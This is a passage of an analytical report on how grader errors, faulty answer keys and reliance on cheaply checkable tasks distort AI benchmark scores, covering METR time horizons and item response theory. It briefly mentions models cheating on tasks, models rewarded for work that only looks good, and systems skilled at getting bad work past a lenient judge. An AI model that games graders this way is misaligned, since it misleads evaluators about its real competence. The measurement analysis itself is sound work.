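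The 10.7% is a share of failures, so s also depends on how many runs passed. Suppose an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of its failures are good. Of every 100 runs, 60 fail, and about six of those are good. Even if all 40 passes are also good, the grader has passed only 40 of about 46 good runs, so s is at most about 0.86.

### When the answer key is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, released in October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from experts. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. The answers are numerical, so grading doesn't require recognising equivalent formulas. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

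Astra at first seemed to have got several other problems wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an answer key and a model could also share an error, which this kind of recheck wouldn't reveal.

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of the questions, and a model makes its own mistakes on different questions. If the model gets 40% of all the questions wrong, errors in the key cause about one in eleven of its apparent failures. If the model gets only 2% wrong, they cause two in three.

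Ansari and colleagues found an even more lopsided split across six physics benchmarks. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors and attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to graders, and only 19 to the model.

### Where the two errors cancel

False acceptances raise the scores of weak systems most, and false rejections lower the scores of strong ones. The two errors cancel when the true pass rate p equals f / (f + 1 − s). With s = 0.85 and f = 0.20, p is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. The formula for the observed pass rate gives these scores below and above that point.

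| True rate p | Bad work passed | Good work rejected | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.015 | 0.265 | +0.165 |
| 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.045 | 0.395 | +0.095 |
| 0.57 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

A perfect system scores only 0.85 with this grader. Several frontier models can have similar scores near the top of the scale because the grader's errors lower all their scores, and a reader may mistake this for a limit on the models' ability. A real improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score by about 10 points instead of 15. On SciCode, the leading models clustered around 60% before the correction.

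By Datacurve's estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions cancel out when a system truly solves about 26% of the tasks, so the benchmark would understate any system that solves more. However, this holds only if the score is meant to measure how often the system solves the reported problem. The same score can still overstate how often maintainers would merge the system's patches.

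The formula also predicts that correcting false rejections will help strong systems more than weak ones. On CritPt, one of the physics benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 32% to 88% and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose from 5% to 28%. But on CMT-Benchmark, another of the six, both models gained about 26 or 27 points. The prediction assumes that s is the same for every system, but a small model may be more likely to misread an unclear question or write its answer in a form the grader rejects.

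### What auditors look for

An audit of failed outputs can find false rejections but not false acceptances, and the reverse is true for passed outputs. With the grader in the table, 78% of the failed outputs from a system with p = 0.95 are good work, while 68% of the passed outputs from a system with p = 0.10 are bad. An auditor could therefore call this grader brittle or lenient depending on which outputs they sampled.

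Many of the audits that found brittle grading looked mainly at failures. OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found faults in 59.4% of them, so that figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and state that they can't estimate false acceptances. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking answers that seemed wrong but don't mention rechecking answers that matched the key.

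On four of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, then removed the flawed ones. Removing only failed questions can by itself raise a score a great deal. They removed 86 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If the model had scored zero on all 86, dropping them would lift its score from 47% to 82%, and the reported corrected score was 79%. The removed questions may well have been flawed, but nobody checked for similar flaws in the questions the model appeared to get right. The rise on CMT-Benchmark, from 61% to 87%, is more convincing because experts reviewed all 50 questions and dropped only one.

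Researchers also find false acceptances when they look for them. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building graders for agent tasks, tested DeepSWE by removing one piece from each reference fix. On 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete fix still got full marks. Datacurve had reported that DeepSWE's tests accepted only 0.3% of wrong patches. Both results could be right if agents rarely submit fixes with that kind of gap.

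In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. They counted an error only if running code reproduced it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable alternative fix. At least 26% of the patches that passed on a cleaned-up set of tasks broke something that had worked before. Both errors were common, but SWE-Gym had less human screening than SWE-bench Verified, and the patches came from a small model.

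Zhang and colleagues also found that, in a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This supports El Filali and Bedar's advice to treat a 0% pass rate over many trials as a sign of a broken task before concluding that the model is incapable.

False rejections are harder to prove than false passes. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, one wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. They had a language model loosen the tests on SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed too strict, and 61% of 2,186 failed patches then passed. But when they forced the model to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of failed patches also passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and on four of these tasks the patches they inspected fixed the reported case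 but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the first group of patches that were good.

Loosening a test can raise f as well as s. Zhang and colleagues usually added the missing requirement to the task description instead of changing the test. On the tasks they repaired this way, the model passed about two more of its eight attempts on average, and on one task it went from zero passes to seven. This method doesn't make it easier for bad work to pass, but only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded.

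## Evaluations built from tasks that are cheap to check

A benchmark can overstate general competence even if its grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a company wants to know how much of its office work an AI could do well. A program can check 40% of the work, such as spreadsheet formulas and database queries. The other 60%, such as planning and advising clients, needs an expert's judgement. If the AI succeeds at 80% of the checkable work and 40% of the rest, it can do 56% of the job. But it would score 78% on a benchmark with 95% checkable items, which overstates how much of the job it can do by 22 points.

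Let v be the share of the benchmark that is checkable, and w the share of the reader's work that is. If the AI succeeds at a share p_c of checkable work and p_h of hard-to-check work, then:

overstatement = (v − w)(p_c − p_h)

In the example, this is 0.55 × 0.40, or 0.22. Adding more items of the same kind reduces the standard error of the score, from about 4 points with 100 items to 0.4 points with 10,000, but doesn't reduce the 22-point overstatement. The overstatement disappears only if the benchmark has the same mix of work as the job, or if the AI is equally good at both kinds of work. If the AI is better at the hard-to-check work, the benchmark understates what it can do.

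### Why benchmarks and training favour the same tasks

The argument that real benchmarks overstate competence in this way has five premises.

1. Benchmark builders favour tasks that they can grade cheaply.
2. AI developers train models by reinforcement on tasks whose outputs a program can check.
3. This training improves performance on checkable tasks more than on other tasks.
4. Benchmarks therefore draw most of their items from the work that models do best.
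5. Readers take the scores as evidence about other kinds of work.

In the survey by Bean and colleagues, benchmarks used exact matching far more often than human ratings, which supports the first premise. Cost also limits what gets tested in other ways. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that GPQA cost about $100,000 to create, or roughly $220 a question, which shocked many academics in 2024. It then considers 50 new software tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to measure how long it takes would require 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, or $20,000 a task. If the tasks also needed expert graders, the cost would be higher.

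The second premise follows from how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, a checker rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If a training run needs a million graded attempts, a thousand computers running a one-second test can grade them all in 17 minutes, while experts who need an hour for each would take a total of 500 working years.

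A checker's accuracy matters as well as its speed. If it accepts good work at rate s and bad work at rate f, good work earns s − f more reward on average. The difference is 0.93 for a test suite with s = 0.98 and f = 0.05, but only 0.21 for a judge with s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, like the ones that graded feedback on students' programs. A model trained with that judge would get a weak signal about quality and would often be rewarded for work that only looks good.

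On the third premise, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both subjects, and answers in them are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Progress also didn't accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Models had no external tools on that benchmark, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that set-up. If that explains the difference, automatic checking isn't enough for faster progress, since a program can grade WeirdML too, and developers also have to train models on similar tasks. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work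 through a problem at length before answering, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

The fourth premise needs a qualification. Once models pass nearly everything on a benchmark, builders replace it with harder items. The new items may be much harder than most work of their kind, even if models do that kind of work best. For example, a model that scores 30% on a new mathematics benchmark may be able to do nearly all the mathematics in an ordinary office. The low score would then understate the model's usefulness, even though the benchmark covers its strongest subject. It is therefore hard to tell from a raw pass rate whether a benchmark overstates or understates what a model can do. Time horizons have this problem less, because they compare the items with how long people take to do them.

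Readers generalise from such measures. METR's chart of time horizons measures software engineering, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it with the implication that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group may be right, since the best available measure can still come from a narrow set of tasks.

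### Formal proof is strict, and AI excels at it

A proof checker such as Lean passes practically no invalid proofs, and by late 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of theorems that had long been open. This is a decisive counterexample to the simple argument that AI looks competent on benchmarks because graders are lenient, and that strict grading would expose its weakness. If that argument were right, AI systems should do worst at formal proof.

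Strict checking helps explain why AI systems do so well at formal theorem proving. In training, a valid proof always gets a higher reward than an invalid one. Strict checking also lets a system make many attempts and keep any that work. If a model proves a theorem on only 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, and the checker identifies which attempt succeeded. The any-of-k score is fair in this case because one valid proof is enough.

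The same search is much less useful with a lenient checker. If the checker passes all the good attempts and 5% of the bad ones, then of every 10,000 attempts it passes 100 good ones and 495 bad ones, so only 17% of the accepted attempts are good. Without any checker, the rate is 1%. A model can therefore be far more useful in a strict domain than in a lenient one, even if it succeeds equally often per attempt.

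The central argument needs to be narrower. Strict grading gives a sound score for its own domain, but that score may mislead about other domains, especially if the checker that made it trustworthy also made the model unusually strong. For example, success at formal proof is good evidence that a model can find proofs, but weaker evidence that it can choose which theorem is worth proving or judge an argument that nobody can translate into Lean.

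Removing unreliably graded tasks from a benchmark can therefore make it overstate competence more. Suppose an evaluation is half coding and half essays, and so is the work the reader cares about. The model succeeds at 80% of the coding and 40% of the essays, so its true rate is 60%. The coding tests are perfect, but the essay judge passes half of the bad essays and 98% of the good ones, so the model scores 69% on essays and about 75% overall. If an evaluator removes the essays because their grading is unreliable, the remaining grading is perfect, but the score rises to 80% and the overstatement grows from about 15 points to 20.

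### Twenty-seven hours on checkable tasks

METR's November 2026 update included both checkable and hard-to-check tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had 50% success time horizons of up to 27 hours. The best horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

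The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. METR normally measures a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would divide or multiply the horizons by 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

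Some of the error probably makes METR's horizons too short. If three people finish a task in two hours and three others give up after six, the average among those who succeeded is two hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

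Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between two and 30 minutes of human time, but it rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing horizons together with plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty.

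These analyses concern how well the horizon describes METR's software tasks. Even a doubling time that is robust to every error in the human times may not apply to management, teaching or choosing a research direction.

### Designing evaluations and scoring philosophy

METR also tried tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

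METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These results can both be true if the bar is lower than being useful to METR. A design could be competent enough to pass and still test something that METR already measures or doesn't need. Readers need both results to see that models have improved without assuming that they can do the job.

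We would also want to know how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would find useful before interpreting a count of zero. Maintainers who reviewed code for METR rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously merged. Human-designed evaluations probably have a high rejection rate too, since most ideas for new research tools aren't worth pursuing. A count of zero would then be weaker evidence against the models, but still a poor result for models that can do 27-hour software tasks.

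We also can't compare the pace of progress on easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is an improvement, but we can't express it in doublings of the time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### The gap inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to measure how well their models do work assigned by their own staff. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on this work than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The results come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents are speeding up its research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without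 help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. The low success rate on inference code is a reason not to assume that AI is equally good at all kinds of coding.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared 80% time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the same models, benchmarks implied horizons 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. With the best model available on September 1 instead, the implied horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

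Naam attributes part of the gap to selection. To grade an AI mechanically, evaluators need tasks with clear-cut success or failure, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. That fits the argument here, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, rather than horizons that METR measured. METR's best result in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and the same model's 80% horizon has to be shorter.

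How much shorter depends on how quickly success falls with length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive element. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Setting this to 0.80 gives t = 0.32h. A 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours, which is 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. The best model in METR's tests may also differ from the agents that OpenAI's staff used, so even the lower ratio may not be due to the tasks alone.

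The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures caused by something other than task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, and Ord's half-life model gives a sense of how much they could matter. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on internal work was probably near three hours. The model would then predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, far more than 12. But if one task in six is impossible as assigned, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, the agents must complete 96% of the possible tasks to complete 80% overall. With the 50% horizon still at three hours, the predicted 80% horizon drops to 14 minutes.

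A few broken assignments could therefore produce most of the shortfall at 80%. A person would also fail at impossible tasks unless they noticed the problem and asked for what was missing, and benchmarks with complete instructions don't test that skill. The 50% horizons are less sensitive to broken assignments, and METR's 27 hours is roughly 7 to 14 times the two to four hours at OpenAI. That gap still matters a lot to anyone using benchmark horizons to predict when AI will do a researcher's job.

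### Does ease of checking explain uneven ability?

If training on checkable rewards makes models strong, models should do best on the tasks that are easiest to check. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed more specifically that agents are strongest at software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. A researcher tested this and other explanations on METR's time-horizon tasks and found little support for any of them.

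The researcher first measured how much harder or easier each task was for AI than expected from its length. For example, if a model is expected to succeed in 60% of its attempts at a task of a given length but succeeds in 80%, the task is 20 percentage points easier than expected. The researcher averaged these differences over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). GPT-5.4 then explored each task's files and tools and answered about 25 questions about the task's properties, most of them yes-or-no. The questions included whether an agent could check its exact score easily and without limit, whether the task resembled common training tasks, and whether an agent could solve it by combining known approaches.

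The researcher had named the three most promising explanations in advance. One covered tasks that take few resources to check and require no new ideas. Another covered tasks where an agent can improve its score in small steps using known approaches, or where the solution is obvious. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the wider set of properties, only the use of known approaches had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of three statistical measures.

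This result is evidence against the idea that one simple property explains which software tasks are easy for AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is worse at hard-to-check work in general, because a program can grade every task in the sample. Similarly, finding that height barely predicts success among professional basketball players wouldn't show that height is useless in basketball, because all of them are tall.

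Other problems could have hidden a real effect. GPT-5.4's answers may have been wrong, and the yes-or-no format discards differences of degree. METR gives a run zero if the model cheats, so a task could look hard only because it was easy to cheat on. The researcher still thinks AI's abilities are uneven, and guesses that the main causes are how closely a task resembles training tasks and whether the AI can improve its solution step by step. The second is related to ease of checking, since an agent can't improve a solution this way unless it can tell which steps helped. But a task can be easy to check and give no such guidance, like a combination lock that reveals only whether the whole code is right.

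### Whether the gains carry over

Much of the dispute about benchmark progress is about how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work. We can express this as a transfer ratio, the improvement on hard-to-check work divided by the improvement on checkable work. Suppose success on the checkable 40% of the office job described at the start rises from 50% to 80%.

| Transfer ratio | Rise in the benchmark score | Rise across the whole job |
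|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5 points | 12 points |
| 1/3 | 29 points | 18 points |
| 1 | 30 points | 30 points |

The benchmark score rises by almost the same amount in every row because 95% of its items are checkable, so we can't use it to determine which row applies. If the ratio is 1, the benchmark measures progress correctly even if the score itself is too high, but if the ratio is 0, more than half of the apparent progress doesn't carry over to the job.

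Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Although they expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as transformative, they object that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. Through a project called CRUX, they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

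The rejections are good evidence of a gap at the time of the test, but showing that the gap is growing would take repeated tests of both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work. METR's results on evaluation design suggest that models are improving at hard-to-check work too, which points to a transfer ratio above 0, but they don't show whether the ratio is closer to 0.1 or 1.

One reason to expect transfer is that different kinds of work share skills. An agent that learns to keep track of a long software project, notice its own mistakes and abandon a failing plan could use the same habits when writing a strategy memo. The correlations Desai and colleagues found between benchmarks weakly support this, because they come only from tasks that a program can score. The habits may also depend on feedback. A programmer who runs tests after every change learns to rely on them, and there are no such tests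 for a memo.

Another reason for optimism is that tasks may seem "unverifiable" mainly because today's checkers are limited. Model judges that once passed most invalid proofs now catch most of them when given a reference solution, and splitting an argument into small steps helps them find hidden premises. As models become better checkers, developers and evaluators can train and test models on more kinds of work. On this view, today's gap between checkable and uncheckable work is partly temporary.

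The argument that better models will make work easier to check is more convincing for some kinds of work than for others. A better model can search a million documents for less money, and it may find errors in a research argument that human experts miss. But it can't make a two-year diet trial finish in a week, and it can't settle which of two poems is better when readers want different things. It might predict the trial's result, but someone would have to wait two years to find out whether such predictions are reliable. And if developers train models with model judges and evaluators then grade with similar ones, scores on hard-to-check work would rise whether the work had improved or the models had learned what the judges overlook.

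People who had no part in the training can distinguish between these possibilities by grading hard-to-check work from successive models to the same standard. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research evaluations regularly with improved models and agent software. Sending human researchers' papers to the same reviewers under the same conditions would also show how much of the rejection rate is due to the reviewers' strictness.

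## How item response theory represents a lenient task

Evaluators often have only a record of which systems passed which items. Item response theory (IRT) uses the pattern in that record to estimate each system's ability and each item's properties. In practice, IRT is good at finding wrong answer keys but poor at finding lenient graders, even though two of its parameters correspond exactly to a grader's error rates and seem to offer a way to measure leniency without paying experts to regrade anything.

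### From one parameter to four

The simplest version of IRT is the Rasch model. It gives the chance that a test-taker of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the earlier formula for raters, without the severity term and written as a probability instead of log odds. A test-taker passes 50% of the time when their ability equals the item's difficulty, 88% when it is two logits higher, and 12% when it is two logits lower.

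The Rasch model assumes that the chance of passing rises equally steeply on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by adding a discrimination parameter, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

If a = 2, a test-taker one logit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a test-taker one logit below it passes 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability.

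Discrimination can also be negative, which means that stronger systems do worse. *Stop Evaluating Models Like It's the 50s* (Vidal, 2026) gives the example of a question that asked for the number of passengers in a disaster. The answer key had 583, the number of people killed, including crew, so a model that recalled the familiar number would pass while one that read the question carefully would fail.

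These curves run from 0 to 1, but on some items even a hopeless test-taker passes now and then, and even an excellent one sometimes fails. The three-parameter model adds a lower asymptote, c, which is the pass rate that the curve approaches as ability falls. For a multiple-choice question with four options, c is usually somewhere near 0.25. The four-parameter model adds an upper asymptote, d, which is the pass rate that the curve approaches as ability rises:

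P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

### Estimating abilities and items together

Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so an evaluator estimates them from a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a pass or failure. A program then searches for the abilities and item parameters that make this table most probable.

Suppose we know that three Rasch items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and that a model passed the first two and failed the third. If the results are independent once we know the model's ability θ, we can multiply their probabilities. This pattern has a probability of 0.27 if θ = 0, 0.33 if θ = 0.8 and 0.23 if θ = 2. The probability is highest when θ is about 0.8, so that is our estimate. We can estimate an item's difficulty from known abilities in the same way, using a column of the table instead of a row.

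When we know neither, the program can alternate between them. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, set out the steps:

1. Choose starting values for all the abilities and item parameters.
2. Hold the items fixed and find the best-fitting ability for each model.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best-fitting parameters for each item.
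4. Rescale everything so that the scale keeps the same zero and unit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

The rescaling is necessary because the predictions depend only on a(θ − b), so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted pass rates the same. Evaluators therefore fix the zero by convention, often by setting the average ability to 0. A model with an ability of 0 is then average among the models in the table, however good or bad those models are at the work.

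Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains that under the Rasch model, the number of items passed contains all the information about ability. Under the two-parameter model, estimated ability also depends on which items were passed. Vidal compared Claude Opus 4.1, which answered 245 of 337 questions correctly, with Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 247. Gemini's estimated ability was almost one standard deviation higher. When two models attempt the same items, the two-parameter formula gives more credit for passing items with high discrimination, whatever their difficulty, although Vidal attributes such gaps to the difficulty of the questions answered. Consistent with the formula, Jo and Wilson attribute differences in ability between equally accurate models to the discrimination of the items they got wrong.

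### The curve that a lenient grader produces

Let P*(θ) be the chance that a system of ability θ does acceptable work on an item, and suppose that it follows a two-parameter curve. If we put P*(θ) in place of p in the formula for the observed pass rate, the chance of a recorded pass is:

P(θ) = s·P*(θ) + f·(1 − P*(θ)) = f + (s − f)·P*(θ)

Writing out P*(θ) gives:

P(θ) = f + (s − f) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

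That is the four-parameter model with c = f and d = s.

Suppose all the items in a domain have a = 1 and b = 0, and the grader has s = 1 and f = 0.4. A model with an ability of −2 does acceptable work on 12% of the items, but the grader passes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.12, or 47%. An evaluator who ignores the leniency and applies the Rasch model with b held at 0 would estimate an ability of ln(0.47/0.53), or about −0.1, which is nearly two logits too high.

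| True ability | Acceptable work | Recorded passes | Rasch estimate (b = 0) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 41% | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| −2 | 12% | 47% | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 93% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Lenient grading inflates ability estimates most for weak systems, as it does pass rates. It also makes progress among weak systems almost invisible, since a real improvement from −4 to −2 raises the estimate by only a quarter of a logit. Even the strongest systems are overstated by at least half a logit, because the grader still passes 40% of their few failures.

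A brittle grader instead understates the ability of strong systems. Datacurve estimates that SWE-Bench Pro's tests have an f of about 0.09 and an s of about 0.76. If we give its tasks a = 1 and b = 0 for illustration, even a perfect system would pass only about 76% of the time, so improving a system could not raise its Rasch ability estimate above about 1.2.

### How leniency turns into low difficulty

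Evaluators rarely know b in advance, and when they estimate it from leniently graded results, some of the leniency shows up as lower difficulty. Suppose three models are already known from strictly graded items to have abilities of −2, 0 and 2, and they pass the lenient items 47%, 70% and 93% of the time. The Rasch curve that best fits these rates has a difficulty of about −1.3, although the true difficulty is 0. The best-fitting two-parameter curve has a difficulty of about −1.7 and a discrimination of about 0.6 instead of 1, so the items appear easy and not very informative.

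| True ability | Lenient items | Fitted two-parameter curve |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (not used in the fit) | 41% | 19% |
| −2 | 47% | 45% |
| 0 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 93% | 91% |

For the three models used in the fit, the wrong curve is off by at most about four percentage points. Detecting the error reliably would take roughly 500 attempts at each ability level.

Without the strictly graded items, the leniency can be impossible to detect. If all the items in the domain share one curve, a strict grader would produce exactly the same three pass rates if the models had abilities of −1.2, −0.3 and 1.5 and the items had a difficulty of −1.1. An evaluator who saw only these results would conclude that the domain is fairly easy and that the models are closer together in ability than they are.

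Any curve that fits the record of passes and failures has at least two possible explanations. The grader may make no mistakes, in which case the curve is the true success rate, or the true success rate may be lower and the grader may pass some bad work. Both explanations assign the same probability to every result in the table, so no model fitted to pass-fail data, whatever its formula, can distinguish a uniformly lenient domain from an easy one.

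A common scale for several domains can hide this difference. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared collection of evaluation results and fits one IRT model to three of its datasets. In that fit, Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, was generally harder than the other two datasets, which include GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The paper suggests that GPQA may soon stop distinguishing between models while Wordle Arena continues to challenge them. That may be right, but some of the difference in estimated difficulty may come from the format, because a blind guess is correct on a quarter of GPQA's questions and almost never solves a Wordle.

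### The lower asymptote needs weak test-takers

If a grader's leniency creates a floor under the pass rate, the floor is easiest to detect in systems that can hardly do the task. In the example, a model with an ability of −4 passes 41% of the lenient items, while the fitted curve predicts 19%. About 50 attempts would be enough to reveal that difference. But few evaluators still test models that weak on current benchmarks, so the estimate of c often depends on results from models that score well above the floor.

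Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such a floor on eight safety benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 language models to 5,255 items. On most of these benchmarks, a pass means refusing a harmful request, so a lenient grader is one that counts a harmful answer as a refusal. The researchers compared item response models with one to four parameters, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter.

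By that criterion, the three-parameter model was better than the two-parameter model on only one benchmark, HarmBench, where a language model judges the responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that the judge may be lenient on some items, which would act like a floor on the pass rate. By a second criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, the three-parameter model wasn't better even on HarmBench. The four-parameter model was never the best.

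These results are weak evidence that the other seven benchmarks have strict graders. The largest four-parameter fit estimated about 5,000 parameters from the responses of about 170 models, and on several benchmarks the program failed to find the best fit. Each model also answered each item only once. A real floor could easily go undetected in such data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend repeating the search for a floor when more models are available.

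An evaluator can also create weak test-takers, such as the agent that did nothing and still passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Random answers or deliberately broken programs would serve the same purpose. Each of these measures the floor directly, but only for one kind of bad work, since a grader that rejects an empty file may still accept a plausible program with a subtle bug.

The share of bad work that a grader passes, f, probably rises as errors become subtler, in which case the curve has no single floor. Suppose that a grader passes 10% of the bad work from a system with an ability of −2 and 50% of the bad work from a system with an ability of 1. On items with a = 1 and b = 0, the two systems would pass 21% and 87% of the time. A floor estimated from the weaker system could be no higher than 0.21, so it would greatly understate the grader's leniency towards the stronger system, whose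 floor is 0.5.

Estimating the upper asymptote instead requires very strong systems, since only they show how much good work a grader rejects. As AI improves, s becomes easier to estimate and f becomes harder. This may be another reason recent audits have found so many false rejections.

### One ability, independent results and a particular set of models

Most IRT analyses assume that a single ability explains all of a system's results. On the safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that a single "safety ability" would hide. Ability on HarmBench therefore had a correlation of about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which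 rewards answering harmless requests.

A single item can require several abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), which presents a method for auditing individual prompts, gives the example of a question about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. The question is meant to test for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence.

When a judge is lenient, passing an item can also depend on another ability, skill at getting bad work past the judge. If every item has the same judge, a system with this skill passes more items, and the extra passes raise its estimated competence in a one-dimensional model. A two-dimensional model might separate this skill from competence, but someone would still have to read the outputs to tell which dimension was which.

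Shared judges also threaten the assumption of independence. Under this assumption, once we know a system's ability, its result on one item doesn't help us predict its result on another. The assumption fails if a judge overlooks the same kind of error on 50 items. Those 50 passes are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50, so the ability estimate looks more precise than it is. The AI models aren't independent of one another either. Takayama and Shimizu note that related models can break the assumptions behind their error margins, and that asking the same model again doesn't add a new test-taker.

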